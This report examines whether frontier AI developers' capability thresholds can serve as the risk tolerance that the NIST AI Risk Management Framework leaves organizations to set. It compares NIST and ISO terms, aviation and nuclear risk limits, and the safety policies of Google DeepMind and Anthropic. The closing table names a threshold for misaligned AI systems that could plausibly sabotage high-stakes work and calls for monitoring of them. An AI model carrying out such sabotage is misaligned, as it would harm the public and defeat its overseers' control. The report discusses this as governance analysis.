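# Capability thresholds as a substitute for risk tolerance under the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

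## What the AI RMF says about risk tolerance

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does not set an acceptable level of risk, so organizations that follow it must decide for themselves how much risk to accept. Developers of the most capable AI models have published safety policies that specify which capabilities require stronger safeguards. The question is whether these capability thresholds can serve as the risk tolerance that NIST leaves organizations to set.

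NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, works on measurement and technical standards and does not regulate AI companies. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed it to offer organizations a resource for managing AI risks. NIST released the framework on 26 January 2023 after several workshops and two public drafts. Adoption is voluntary, according to NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework is intended for all organizations that design, develop, deploy or use AI, in any sector, from a hospital buying a triage tool to a company training a frontier model.

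The core of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a set of four functions. Govern covers the policies, roles and culture an organization needs to manage risk, and it applies throughout the other three. Under Map, the organization works out what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could hurt, which should be enough for a first go/no-go decision. Measure covers testing and tracking, by quantitative or qualitative methods, before and during deployment. Under Manage, the organization ranks the risks it has found, responds to them and decides whether to go ahead. Each function is divided into categories and numbered subcategories, so Map 1.5 is the fifth subcategory in the first category of Map. The subcategories describe outcomes to reach and are not a checklist. They have no fixed order, though NIST expects most users to put Govern in place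 first and then turn to Map.

### Risk, risk tolerance and residual risk

NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. For harmful events, it calls risk "a function of" the two but does not specify the function. A common choice is to multiply them, which makes a one-in-ten chance of losing $1 million equal to a one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 billion, since both come to $100,000. An organization that considers the second risk worse is using a different function, which NIST's definition allows.

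The AI RMF defines risk tolerance as an organization's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives", wording NIST adapted from a risk management vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The definition fits a bank deciding how many bad loans it can absorb. The usual worry about AI is harm to people outside the organization, and there the definition fits less well because the organization declares its readiness while other people bear much of the risk. NIST acknowledges this a page later when it writes that residual risk "directly impacts end users or affected individuals and communities".

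The AI RMF defines residual risk in two slightly different ways. The first definition, also from ISO, is the risk remaining after risk treatment, that is, after whatever the organization has done to reduce it. The second, under Manage 1.4, is "the sum of all unmitigated risks". Suppose a filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests to a model. The risk from the 5% that get through is residual under the first definition, but a company reading the second literally could argue that it has mitigated this risk and need not count it. The rest of this report uses the first definition because it is more useful.

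### The passage on tolerance, claim by claim

Section 1.2.2 of the framework is less than a page long. It begins by stating that organizations can use the AI RMF to prioritize risks, but that "it does not prescribe risk tolerance". These statements are compatible because an organization can rank ten risks from worst to mildest without knowing which are too large to accept.

According to NIST, no single risk tolerance suits every organization, because the acceptable level of risk is "highly contextual and application and use-case specific" and organizations have different priorities and resources. Tolerances are also likely to change as AI systems, policies and norms do, so an organization that has set one should expect to revisit it.

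Law and norms come in as influences. Legal or regulatory requirements can influence a tolerance, and so can policies and norms from system owners, industries, communities or policy makers. Where a sector or profession already has guidelines on risk criteria and tolerance, organizations should follow them. Banking shows what such guidance can look like. In a supervisory framework for bank examiners, the US bank regulator OCC (2026) includes an illustrative method for sorting banks' AI systems into risk tiers. (The document speaks of "Super Intelligence", a label that NIST has also taken up.)

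Where no established guidelines exist, the AI RMF says that "organizations should define reasonable risk tolerance", but NIST gives no test for what is reasonable. The Playbook, a companion resource with suggested actions for each item of the framework, comes a little closer to providing one. According to a copy at myctrl.tools, organizations can document what criteria and assumptions they used in developing their tolerances, and how they "identified maximum allowable risk tolerance". These are useful things for an auditor to ask about, but an organization could answer in full and still have chosen a terrible maximum.

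Users of the framework are most likely to overlook NIST's statement that, as far as the difficulties of specifying a tolerance are still unsolved, a framework for managing risk may be "not yet readily applicable" in some contexts. The statement is heavily hedged, but its logic is clear enough from the section's closing sentence, in which organizations define a tolerance before using the AI RMF to manage risks. NIST does not say whether an organization in such a context should wait, stop or carry on with some substitute. Elsewhere it asks organizations to document the risks they cannot measure and to consider ways of tracking them, and it warns that a failure to measure a risk does not show the risk to be either high or low.

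### Where the framework needs a tolerance

How much depends on this missing quantity becomes visible in the functions. Four items, one from each, cannot do their job without it.

| Item | NIST's wording | What the tolerance is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Govern 1.3 | "the needed level of risk management activities based on the organization's risk tolerance" | Deciding how much effort to spend |
| Map 1.5 | "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented" | Putting the tolerance on record |
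| Measure 2.6 | "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance" | Judging whether a system is safe enough to deploy |
| Manage 1.1 | "whether its development or deployment should proceed" | Deciding to go on or stop |

Map 1.5 is the only one of the four subcategories that produces a risk tolerance, which the other three then use. Manage 1.1 does not mention tolerance by name, so its dependence is an inference, but a reasonable one, because an organization with no view of how much risk is too much must use other grounds, such as whether the product works, to decide whether to proceed. NIST also ties two lesser matters to tolerance: the costs an organization should examine when a system makes errors (Map 3.2) and how far it should consult outside experts and affected communities (Measure 1.3).

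Measure 2.6 is the closest the framework comes to a formula. It requires R ≤ T for any system the organization is going to deploy, where R is the system's residual risk and T is the organization's risk tolerance. R is a matter of likelihood and severity, so T has to be expressed in those terms too. Because R is the risk that remains after safeguards, a very capable model with strong safeguards may pass while a weaker model with none may fail. R depends on what the model can do, who can access it, what they want and how well the safeguards hold up. A developer that knows only the model's capabilities therefore can't yet determine R, and still has to set T.

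Under this item, the organization also has to demonstrate, not just declare, that the system is safe and can fail safely, particularly when something pushes it beyond the limits of its knowledge. It is hard to see how anyone could demonstrate that a risk stays below a tolerance unless that tolerance is stated precisely enough to tell whether a given risk exceeds it.

### The clause on stopping

The AI RMF comes near to setting a limit in the section after the one on risk tolerance. NIST writes there that where an AI system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels", "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organization can manage the risks sufficiently. It gives three examples: significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are already occurring, or "catastrophic risks are present". This is strong language for a voluntary document. It covers development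 as well as deployment, so an organization would not satisfy it by keeping a dangerous model in-house.

The AI RMF's clause on unacceptable risk still sets no level, because "unacceptable" is the word a risk tolerance is supposed to explain. The examples of imminent and occurring harm need little explanation, since the harm has arrived or is about to. The example of catastrophic risks, which are what frontier model developers mostly worry about, is harder to apply. NIST defines risk in terms of both severity and probability. "Catastrophic" describes the severity, but the clause gives no probability at which such a risk becomes unacceptable.

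The clause on halting work when catastrophic risks are "present" doesn't specify how probable a catastrophe must be. If any chance is enough, however small, the clause is hard to reconcile with the preceding paragraph, where NIST warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive. If some probability is low enough to accept, the reader has to supply the number. Two developers might each estimate a one in 10,000 chance per year that their model helps someone carry out a mass-casualty attack. One could stop work and cite the clause, while the other could continue on the grounds that so small a risk is not "present" in the sense intended. Nothing in the text shows either of them to be wrong. The condition for resuming work has the same gap, because it requires risks to be "sufficiently managed" without defining what is sufficient.

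### Why NIST left the level open

The initial draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, dated 17 March 2022, explains the reasons more fully than the final text. The corresponding passage, headed "Risk Thresholds", described thresholds as values that set concrete decision points and "trigger a response, action, or escalation", which is close to how AI developers now use the word. Thresholds could also mark the point at which the question becomes whether anyone should build or deploy a system at all, rather than how to manage its risk better. Chris McClean, who annotated the draft for the consultancy Avanade, gave the example of a customer-service chatbot that might anger people. A company could count the customers who escalate to a human each day and launch a review when the count reaches 20.

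NIST defined thresholds but declined to prescribe any. It explained that tolerance depends on context and use, so system owners, organizations, industries, communities or regulators should set the thresholds through policies and norms. It included regulators because they often act on behalf of individuals or societies.

The final AI RMF is softer than the draft. It no longer defines a threshold in this passage, and it says that policies and norms "influence" risk tolerances, whereas in the draft they were the means of setting thresholds. It also redefines risk tolerance as an organization's readiness to bear risk, rather than a level of risk acceptable "to organizations or society", although that phrase remains in a nearby sentence. NIST declined throughout to prescribe risk tolerance. Commenters at UC Berkeley noted this in the second draft, where the wording was almost the same as in the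 final text, and agreed with NIST that the framework could still help organizations prioritize risks.

The 2023 text suggests two further reasons why NIST set no acceptable level of risk. Businesses, governments, academics and civil society still disagreed about how to weigh harms against costs and benefits, so NIST had no settled method for deriving one. NIST had also set out from the start to write something "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive" that would suit any AI technology under any legal regime, and a single level would not have made sense for résumé screeners, medical devices and frontier models alike.

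These are good reasons not to set a tolerance in a document that covers everything, but weaker reasons for never setting one anywhere. Even if tolerance varies with context, it may be possible to state one for a single context, and NIST could do so in its "profiles", which apply the framework to a particular sector or technology. Its generative AI profile, released in July 2024, again starts from the "risk tolerance, and resources of the Framework user" (quoted from the copy in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*). NIST does seem to regard this as a gap. Its roadmap for the framework lists guidance on methods for developing reasonable risk tolerances among its ten top priorities, though it says NIST's own involvement will depend partly on resources. Even that guidance would only cover how to arrive at a tolerance, and organizations would still have to set their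 own.

### The state of the revision

NIST is revising the framework, but apparently not its treatment of risk tolerance. The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 gave NIST several tasks. The one that concerns the AI RMF is to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a newer notice at the top of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), a web copy of the framework's opening pages. None of these subjects comes up in the tolerance passage, the clause on stopping or the four items above. The most obvious target is Govern 3, which deals with workforce diversity.

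No revised text seems to have come out by early December 2026. NIST's page for the framework still offers version 1.0 for download and describes it as "being revised". NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the web copy of the chapter on risk, reproduces the tolerance passage word for word under a notice that a new version is in progress. NIST had retitled its AI topic page by 30 September 2026, and its *Super intelligence* (2017) still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. Saxton's *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (2026), an outside cross-reference, still used the 2023 version on 10 November, which is weak evidence that no revision had appeared by then.

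Related work has moved faster. NIST released a concept note in April 2026 for a profile on critical infrastructure, and its 2 November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), announced a report on handling AI incidents that also stems from the Action Plan. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft on managing technology risk within an enterprise's wider risk management, lists "risk appetite" and "risk tolerance" among its keywords, but it belongs with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and does not amend the AI RMF.

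NIST could go further than the Action Plan requires and rewrite the tolerance passage while it is revising the document. If it doesn't, the next planned opportunity is a review with formal input from the AI community, which NIST expects to hold no later than 2028.

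## What a statement of risk tolerance has to contain

An organization that follows the AI RMF today has to write its own risk tolerance, whatever NIST does with the tolerance passage, and needs a precise one to meet Measure 2.6. In this report, a sentence about acceptable risk counts as a tolerance statement if two people who apply it and agree on the facts about a system will also agree on whether the system's risk is acceptable. Many sentences in company policies look like tolerance statements but fail this test, partly because the vocabulary of risk management makes it easy to confuse different concepts.

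### Appetite, criteria, tolerance and acceptance

NIST took its definition of risk tolerance from ISO's *Risk management* (2009), better known as Guide 73. ISO has since moved the vocabulary into a 2022 standard, with only small changes to the terms used here, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces that standard in full. Risk appetite is the "amount and type of risk" an organization is willing to pursue or retain. A developer that will build models good at hacking but won't train one on pathogen data has expressed a risk appetite. Risk criteria are the terms of reference for judging a risk's significance, such as a scale of expected deaths per year. Risk tolerance is the readiness to bear residual risk. Risk acceptance is an "informed decision to take a particular risk", such as releasing a certain model on a certain day.

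Risk acceptance is the term most easily confused with risk tolerance in practice. A company that knowingly releases a risky model has accepted its risk, whether or not it ever set a limit. If an observer infers the company's tolerance from what it released, every release will be within tolerance. The remedy is to set risk criteria before assessing the risk, which is the order given in ISO 31000, a general guideline on risk management (ISO, 2018). ISO offers the guideline as good practice and not for certification, so a company can't use an ISO 31000 certificate to prove that it followed this order.

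NIST's IR 8286 series, which explains how cybersecurity fits into an organization's wider risk management, places appetite and tolerance in a hierarchy that ISO's definitions don't contain. According to *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), senior leaders state an appetite in broad terms, and managers below them turn it into tolerances, which are always more specific. In one example, a retailer's appetite is that it must minimize disruptions to customer-facing websites. The matching tolerance lets regional managers permit outages of up to 4 hours for no more than 5% of customers.

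The series also has no single definition of tolerance. Quinn, Ivy and colleagues use one from the White House budget office, "the acceptable level of variance in performance relative to the achievement of objectives". In a companion report from the same month, *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025) use ISO's "readiness" in their glossary. NIST's online glossary entry *risk tolerance* lists ten definitions from NIST publications, several of which make tolerance a level of risk. Usage elsewhere is even looser. eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *ISO 31000:2018* explains risk criteria as a way to determine the amount and type of risk an organization can tolerate, which conflates three of ISO's terms.

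These definitions treat risk tolerance as three different kinds of thing: an attitude (readiness), a quantity (a level of risk) and a distance from a target (variance in performance). Variance suits website outages, where the target is a working site and small shortfalls are routine, but it suits mass-casualty attacks badly, because a developer would have to set a target of zero attacks and then state how large a deviation from zero it would accept. Only a level of risk fits the comparison in Measure 2.6. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reads NIST this way, treating its "risk tolerances" as another name for risk thresholds, meaning limits on the likelihood and severity of harm.

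### Five elements of a usable statement

Quinn, Chua and colleagues ask for tolerance statements with "clear and measurable boundaries" where possible. Drawing such a boundary takes five elements:

1. The harm, and how severe it is.
2. Its likelihood over a stated period or amount of use.
3. The baseline for comparison, and whether the estimate counts safeguards.
4. The decision that follows when the risk exceeds the limit.
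5. Who has authority to set the limit, and who applies it.

No standard contains exactly this list, but a statement that lacks any one of the five leaves some cases undecided.

A risk limit needs to specify the severity of the harm it covers. Without a severity, a limit of "one in 10,000 per year" on cyberattacks treats an attack that costs a shop $10,000 the same as one that shuts down a country's hospitals. The limit also needs a scope, meaning which risks it counts together. Koessler and colleagues describe how US rocket launches used to face three separate limits of 30 in a million, for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total allowed rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, but a launch with a debris risk of 60 in a million and no other risk would fail the old rule and pass the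 new one. An AI developer faces the same choice between one limit for each kind of catastrophe and one for all of them together.

The statement from NIST's retailer lacks the second element, a time period. It allows outages of up to 4 hours for 5% of customers, so a site that failed one customer in twenty for four hours every day would comply. The gap between how strict a limit sounds and what it permits can be much larger with AI. At a billion queries a day, a limit of one harmful event per billion queries allows about one event a day. A short period can also exclude harms that take longer to occur. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit AI companies because it matches the business cycle, but they note that someone building a biological weapon may need several years, which would put the harm outside the period.

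A statement of risk tolerance also has to specify whether its limit applies to risk before or after treatment. Suppose a model poses a risk of 20 in 10,000 per year without its misuse filter and 1 in 10,000 with it. Under a limit of 5 in 10,000, the model passes only if the estimate counts the filter. The AI RMF gives little guidance on this because NIST left out the words in ISO's definition that restrict tolerance to risk after treatment. However, Measure 2.6 compares the tolerance with residual risk, which in effect restores that restriction.

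The baseline matters just as much. Suppose a developer estimates a 5 in 10,000 chance per year that someone uses its model to carry out a successful attack of a certain kind. This is the model's absolute risk, which is measured without a baseline. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds relative to a stated baseline. If the attacker would have succeeded with a competitor's model in 4 of those 5 cases, the marginal risk relative to competitors' models is 1 in 10,000. If the attacker would have succeeded with only textbooks and search engines in 1 of the 5 cases, the marginal risk relative to that baseline is 4 in 10,000. Under a limit of 2 in 10,000, the model passes only when the baseline is competitors' models.

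Koessler and colleagues generally prefer marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger such as cybercrime. This is reasonable, because a developer that withholds its model does not prevent attacks that would have happened without it. They want the increase stated as a difference and not as a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They also worry that companies could each behave recklessly because they expect their competitors to. The worry is justified, because if ten developers in turn each add 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk as it stood the day before, all ten stay within a marginal limit of 2 in 10,000, but together they raise the risk by about 10 in 10,000.

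The fourth element is a decision that follows when the risk exceeds the limit. Quinn, Ivy and colleagues say practitioners can reduce the risk with security controls, transfer some of it, for instance through insurance, avoid it by redesigning the system, or go back to their managers and "revisit the risk tolerance itself". Revisiting the tolerance is sensible for a university that expects to lose some laptops, since its first guess at a limit may have been wrong. But without the fourth element, an organization can respond to any breach this way, and if it raises the limit every time, it never has to do anything else. The decision doesn't have to be a ban. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a limit could require a company to notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto, or to run deeper evaluations.

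The fifth element, authority, covers who may change the limit and who checks the risk estimates, and one person should probably not do both. Companies have strong incentives to conclude after the fact that a risk was acceptable, and a limit set in advance makes this harder. As Koessler and colleagues acknowledge, it also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. A product manager who controls the estimate but can't change the limit will feel pressure to lower the estimate. ISO's vocabulary defines a "risk owner" as someone with the accountability and authority to manage a risk, but naming an owner does not settle who may change the limit or who checks the owner's estimates.

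### Two limits from other industries

Setting an acceptable level of risk is an ordinary step in safety engineering. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) lists it alongside identifying hazards and assessing, controlling and monitoring their risks. Koessler and colleagues report two well-known risk limits, one from US aviation and one from the UK nuclear industry. The table compares them with the kind of sentence companies put in their policies.

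| Element | US aviation | UK nuclear | "We keep risk at acceptable levels" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | Failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | Death of a member of the public | Missing |
| Likelihood and period | At most 1 in a billion per flight-hour | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | Missing |
| Baseline and safeguards | Absolute risk, with backup systems counted | Absolute risk, with the plant's protections counted | Missing |
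| Decision | Improve the design before it can enter service | Depends on which of three bands the risk falls in | "Keep" implies some response but not which |
| Authority | Regulator sets the limit, manufacturer shows compliance | Regulator sets the limits, operator shows compliance | The company, by implication |

The aviation limit defines the harm as an event rather than a number of deaths, so engineers can calculate how often systems fail without predicting how many people will be on board. Backup systems count because a failure that a backup catches does not prevent a safe landing. The short form of the limit does not specify whether the one in a billion applies to each dangerous failure separately or to all of them together. For an aircraft with a hundred such possible failures, the total permitted risk differs by a factor of a hundred, so the detailed certification rules have to specify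 which is meant.

Because the limit is per flight-hour, it also allows total risk to grow with traffic. A fleet that flies 50 million hours a year exactly at the limit would have such a failure about once in 20 years. If traffic grows tenfold, the expected rate becomes one every two years, even though every aircraft still complies. Anyone concerned about the total number of crashes would need a second limit, set per year for the whole fleet.

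The nuclear criterion sets two limits on a person's annual risk of dying from the plant's operation. Someone exposed for 50 years would have about a 1 in 200 chance of dying this way at the upper limit and about a 1 in 20,000 chance at the lower limit. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce, and risk below the lower limit is broadly acceptable. Between the limits, the operator has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a principle that Koessler and colleagues trace to the UK's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974.

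Under ALARP, an operator has to keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. Suppose a new valve would prevent harm worth £1 million. If the valve cost £1.5 million, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP would probably still require it because the excess is not gross. If it cost £50 million, the operator could refuse. Supporters value ALARP because it keeps operators reducing risk after they have met the upper limit. Critics say it is vague, encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation. It does seem vague in the middle band, since "grossly" fixes no ratio, but the two numbers limit the problem by setting where that judgment applies.

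The criterion covers only the risk to an individual, which could be the same whether an accident would kill one neighbour or a thousand. Regulators often add separate limits on societal risk, the risk that a single event kills many people. These limits would be the more relevant model for AI catastrophes.

Applying either industry's limit to AI would take a lot of work. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports a discussion in which some experts objected that frontier systems are new, change constantly and have general uses, so there is little incident data for estimating risk. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss limits for it. The objection is about how well anyone can estimate the risk. It doesn't weaken the case for the five elements, because a developer can write down what it would refuse to accept before it can measure how close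 it is to that limit.

### Testing "we keep risk at acceptable levels"

No fact about a system could contradict the company's sentence, unlike the other two statements in the table. If the company releases a model with a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster, it can say that it finds 1% acceptable. The sentence contains half of the fifth element, since "we" suggests that the company sets the level, and very little of the fourth. It uses the word "acceptable" instead of specifying a harm, likelihood or baseline.

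Real commitments tend to be a little better than this. Google promised in 2018 that where there was a material risk of harm it would proceed only where "we believe that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks". Koessler and colleagues count this as a risk threshold, "albeit a very vague one". It contains a decision rule, makes clear that the decision rests on Google's own belief, and adds a comparison with benefits that the bare sentence lacks. But the promise doesn't specify a likelihood or define the harm, so two people could agree on every fact about a product and still disagree about whether Google had kept its word.

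A statement with all five elements might read as follows, with invented numbers. The chance that someone uses the company's models, with safeguards in place, to kill more than 1,000 people must stay below 1 in 100,000 per year, counting every such attack even if the attacker could have used another tool. If the estimate is higher, the company withdraws the models responsible until it falls below the limit. The board sets the limit, and an outside assessor approves the estimate. People could dispute any part of this statement, for example by arguing that the limit is far too high or that no one can estimate such a risk, but they would know what they were disagreeing about. A scale in words can replace the number if its categories are clear enough to decide cases, although Koessler and colleagues found that regulators very rarely use such scales.

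### Whose tolerance counts

The invented statement leaves the level to the company's board, and one can ask why a board should decide what probability of 1,000 strangers dying is acceptable. ISO's definition of tolerance takes more account of those strangers than the AI RMF's does, because it also covers the readiness to bear risk of an "interested party", which can be anyone the decision affects. NIST replaced "interested party" with "AI actor", a term it mostly uses for those who help build, deploy or operate a system. ISO's wording covers people who live near a nuclear plant, but it is doubtful that NIST's covers their counterparts in AI.

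Some companies already treat safety risks differently from other business risks. Rio Tinto's *Risk management standard* defines the mining company's risk appetite as the risk it is willing to take on to meet its objectives, but requires health and safety risks to be kept as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds for AI. Setting a threshold means deciding how much to value a life, how much weight to give future generations and how cautious to be under deep uncertainty, and a company has no special standing to decide any of these. Participants in the OECD discussion also thought thresholds involve many value judgments, which precise numbers can conceal, and wanted governments, civil society, academics and the public to help set them alongside developers. A company's incentives are also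 a problem, because a company worth $10 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can lose at most $10 billion, so it has a financial reason to count only about 1% of the harm.

The objection that public authorities lack the information to set a risk tolerance is partly right. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, so officials would be choosing a number for a technology they understand less well. Koessler and colleagues accept that a regulator would need a lot of effort and expertise to check whether a company's estimates are sound. But they also say that governments hold the intelligence on malicious actors and on society's weak points, so a company working alone lacks relevant information too. The objection also applies mainly to estimating risk, rather than to deciding how much risk is acceptable. An aviation regulator can decide how often a catastrophic failure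 may happen without knowing how to design a wing. It would need some sense of the benefits at stake and of what further safety would cost, but it could require companies to provide that information.

Regulators disagree widely, which is a harder problem for the public-authority view. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. The UK's limit for transporting dangerous substances is a yearly likelihood of 1 in a million, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few did a systematic cost-benefit analysis. So the argument for public authority has to rest on regulators answering to the people at risk, who can object to the level and get it changed, and not on regulators knowing the right number.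 US nuclear regulators, for instance, took public comments when they set their safety goals.

A second reply is that the AI RMF already lets law and norms shape an organization's tolerance. This works where a binding limit exists, because a public authority has set the level and the organization applies it. Although NIST could hardly have done more in a voluntary document, the framework doesn't supply a limit where the law sets none. The organization then defines a "reasonable" tolerance for itself, and the framework gives outsiders no say in it beyond any consultation the organization chooses to hold.

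For harms that fall mostly on people outside the company, the stronger case is for a public body to set the limit and for companies to show that they meet it, roughly as in aviation. In the meantime, Koessler and colleagues want companies to start experimenting with their own limits. A company's limit would not have the same authority, but publishing it would let regulators and the public see what level of risk the company had chosen on their behalf.

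## What capability thresholds are and how developers use them

Developers of frontier models have mostly published capability thresholds rather than limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards or other action. For example, a framework might require the developer to put strong misuse filters on a model once it can give a science graduate significant help in making a biological weapon. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes such thresholds in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* as the points where capabilities "would pose severe risk and require new mitigations".

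### What a capability threshold is not

A compute threshold is a limit set on the number of operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. A developer can work out this number before training starts, so it is useful for deciding which models to examine more closely. But training methods improve, so a model below the threshold today may have capabilities that required far more computation two years ago.

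A benchmark score is a result on a fixed test, such as 80% on a set of virology questions. It is evidence about a capability, but people can disagree about how good that evidence is. In October 2024, Anthropic moved away from naming its tests in advance. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), predefined tests could miss new risks or be triggered well before the level that worried the company. Anthropic began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold.

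A safeguard standard describes protections. Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for example, includes filters that block dangerous requests and controls against theft of the model's weights, the trained numbers needed to run a copy. The term often causes confusion because Anthropic used "AI Safety Level" for both models and safeguards until October 2024, when it restricted the term to safeguards.

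A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. If one company publishes its model's weights and another keeps an equally capable model behind filters, both models cross the same capability thresholds, but the first could exceed a risk threshold that the second stays below.

### Origins

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also names the NIST AI RMF, credits METR with first proposing policies of this kind. Anthropic adopted its own on 19 September 2023. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes the original commitment as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first policy listed capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and Anthropic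 promised to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The capability levels were a means of keeping risk acceptable, but they did not state how much risk was acceptable.

Governments took up the idea in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments are worded in terms of risk tolerance, but they let companies define the thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the deployment setting or other factors. Although they had promised to identify intolerable risk, most companies delivered a list of capabilities.

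METR counted twelve developers with published policies, including Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has worked on common terms, including in a 2025 technical report on risk taxonomy and thresholds. But the terms still differ a good deal between companies.

### One biological threshold from threat to action

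Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, calls its main thresholds "critical capability levels". One of them, "CBRN uplift level 1", covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this level if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help, or "uplift", in certain reference scenarios to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

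The company first builds a threat model by identifying the main foreseeable ways an AI model could lead to severe harm. For example, a small group with some laboratory training and a modest budget might know roughly what it wants to make but keep failing, with no expert to ask. An AI model could give the group the advice it lacks. This example is hypothetical because the framework does not spell out the reference scenarios.

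**The dangerous capability.** Google DeepMind then defines the level as the minimum set of capabilities a model needs for the route to work. In the example, the model would have to get the group past the steps where the group would otherwise fail, so the ability to pass a biology exam would not be enough. The baseline is a world without generative AI, so a model that provides this help reaches the level even if a competitor's chatbot already provides it too.

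Before the first external release of a new frontier model, the company runs "early warning evaluations" aimed at the threat scenarios. Testers give the model tools and extra computing time where appropriate, because determined users would do the same. The company also sets an alert threshold slightly below the critical level, because a model could otherwise pass one assessment and cross the critical level before the next. The company can use expert opinion as well as test results to judge whether a model has reached the alert threshold, and the framework gives no scores for it.

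When a model sets off the alert, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level, consulting internal and outside experts as needed, and draws up a response plan. If the model is far from that level and its risks still seem acceptable, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

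If the company decides that the model has reached the capability threshold, it has to secure the weights and guard against misuse. For the weights, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which takes the second of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It recommends nothing stronger because the people who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to be capable of stealing it. The company also allows itself to accept weaker security, for instance if the protection matches what other developers give similar models.

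The company builds safeguards against misuse, tests whether people can get around them, and writes an assessment of the residual risk, along with a safety case (an argument that reviewers can assess). The "appropriate governance function" inside the company must find the residual risk acceptable before any external release, though small, low-risk releases may be exempt. For misuse levels, this step does not apply to internal use or further development.

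When a model reaches the threshold, Google DeepMind still has to decide whether the remaining risk is "acceptable" before releasing it. The framework lists considerations for that decision but doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. Reviewers can consider how well the safeguards work, how many people will have access, how often similar misuse has happened before, and what other companies' models offer. If a rival's model is as capable and has weaker safeguards, a new release probably adds little risk. This baseline differs from the one for capability, which the company measures against a world without generative AI.

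Google DeepMind makes no second decision about a model that reaches none of the thresholds. It deems the model's risk acceptable because the model should lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to the harmful scenarios. Version 3.1 narrowed this exception by adding "tracked capability levels", which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. A model that reaches the tracked level for CBRN weapons also needs a residual risk assessment, though not a safety case.

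In ordinary risk analysis, the definition's phrase "expected harm" means likelihood multiplied by severity. On that reading, the definition contains a likelihood, but nobody outside the company can tell what it is. It is also unclear whether "severe scale" describes the attack itself or the expected harm.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) listed version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since 8 July, as current. The policy sets out its thresholds in a three-column table, condensed here. "Red-teaming" means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses, and a misaligned AI system pursues goals its developer did not intend.

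| Capability or usage threshold | Anthropic's plan as a company | Recommendation for the whole industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Non-novel chemical or biological weapons.** The model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections, including misuse classifiers, access controls, red-teaming and security controls. | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. |
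| **Novel chemical or biological weapons.** The model can replace the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and give policymakers advice on the most worrying pathways. | A similar argument that also holds against well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's level 4. |
| **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** People rely heavily on the system, and it could plausibly commit sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe. | Report on capabilities, propensities, monitoring and the overall level of risk. | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out such sabotage. |
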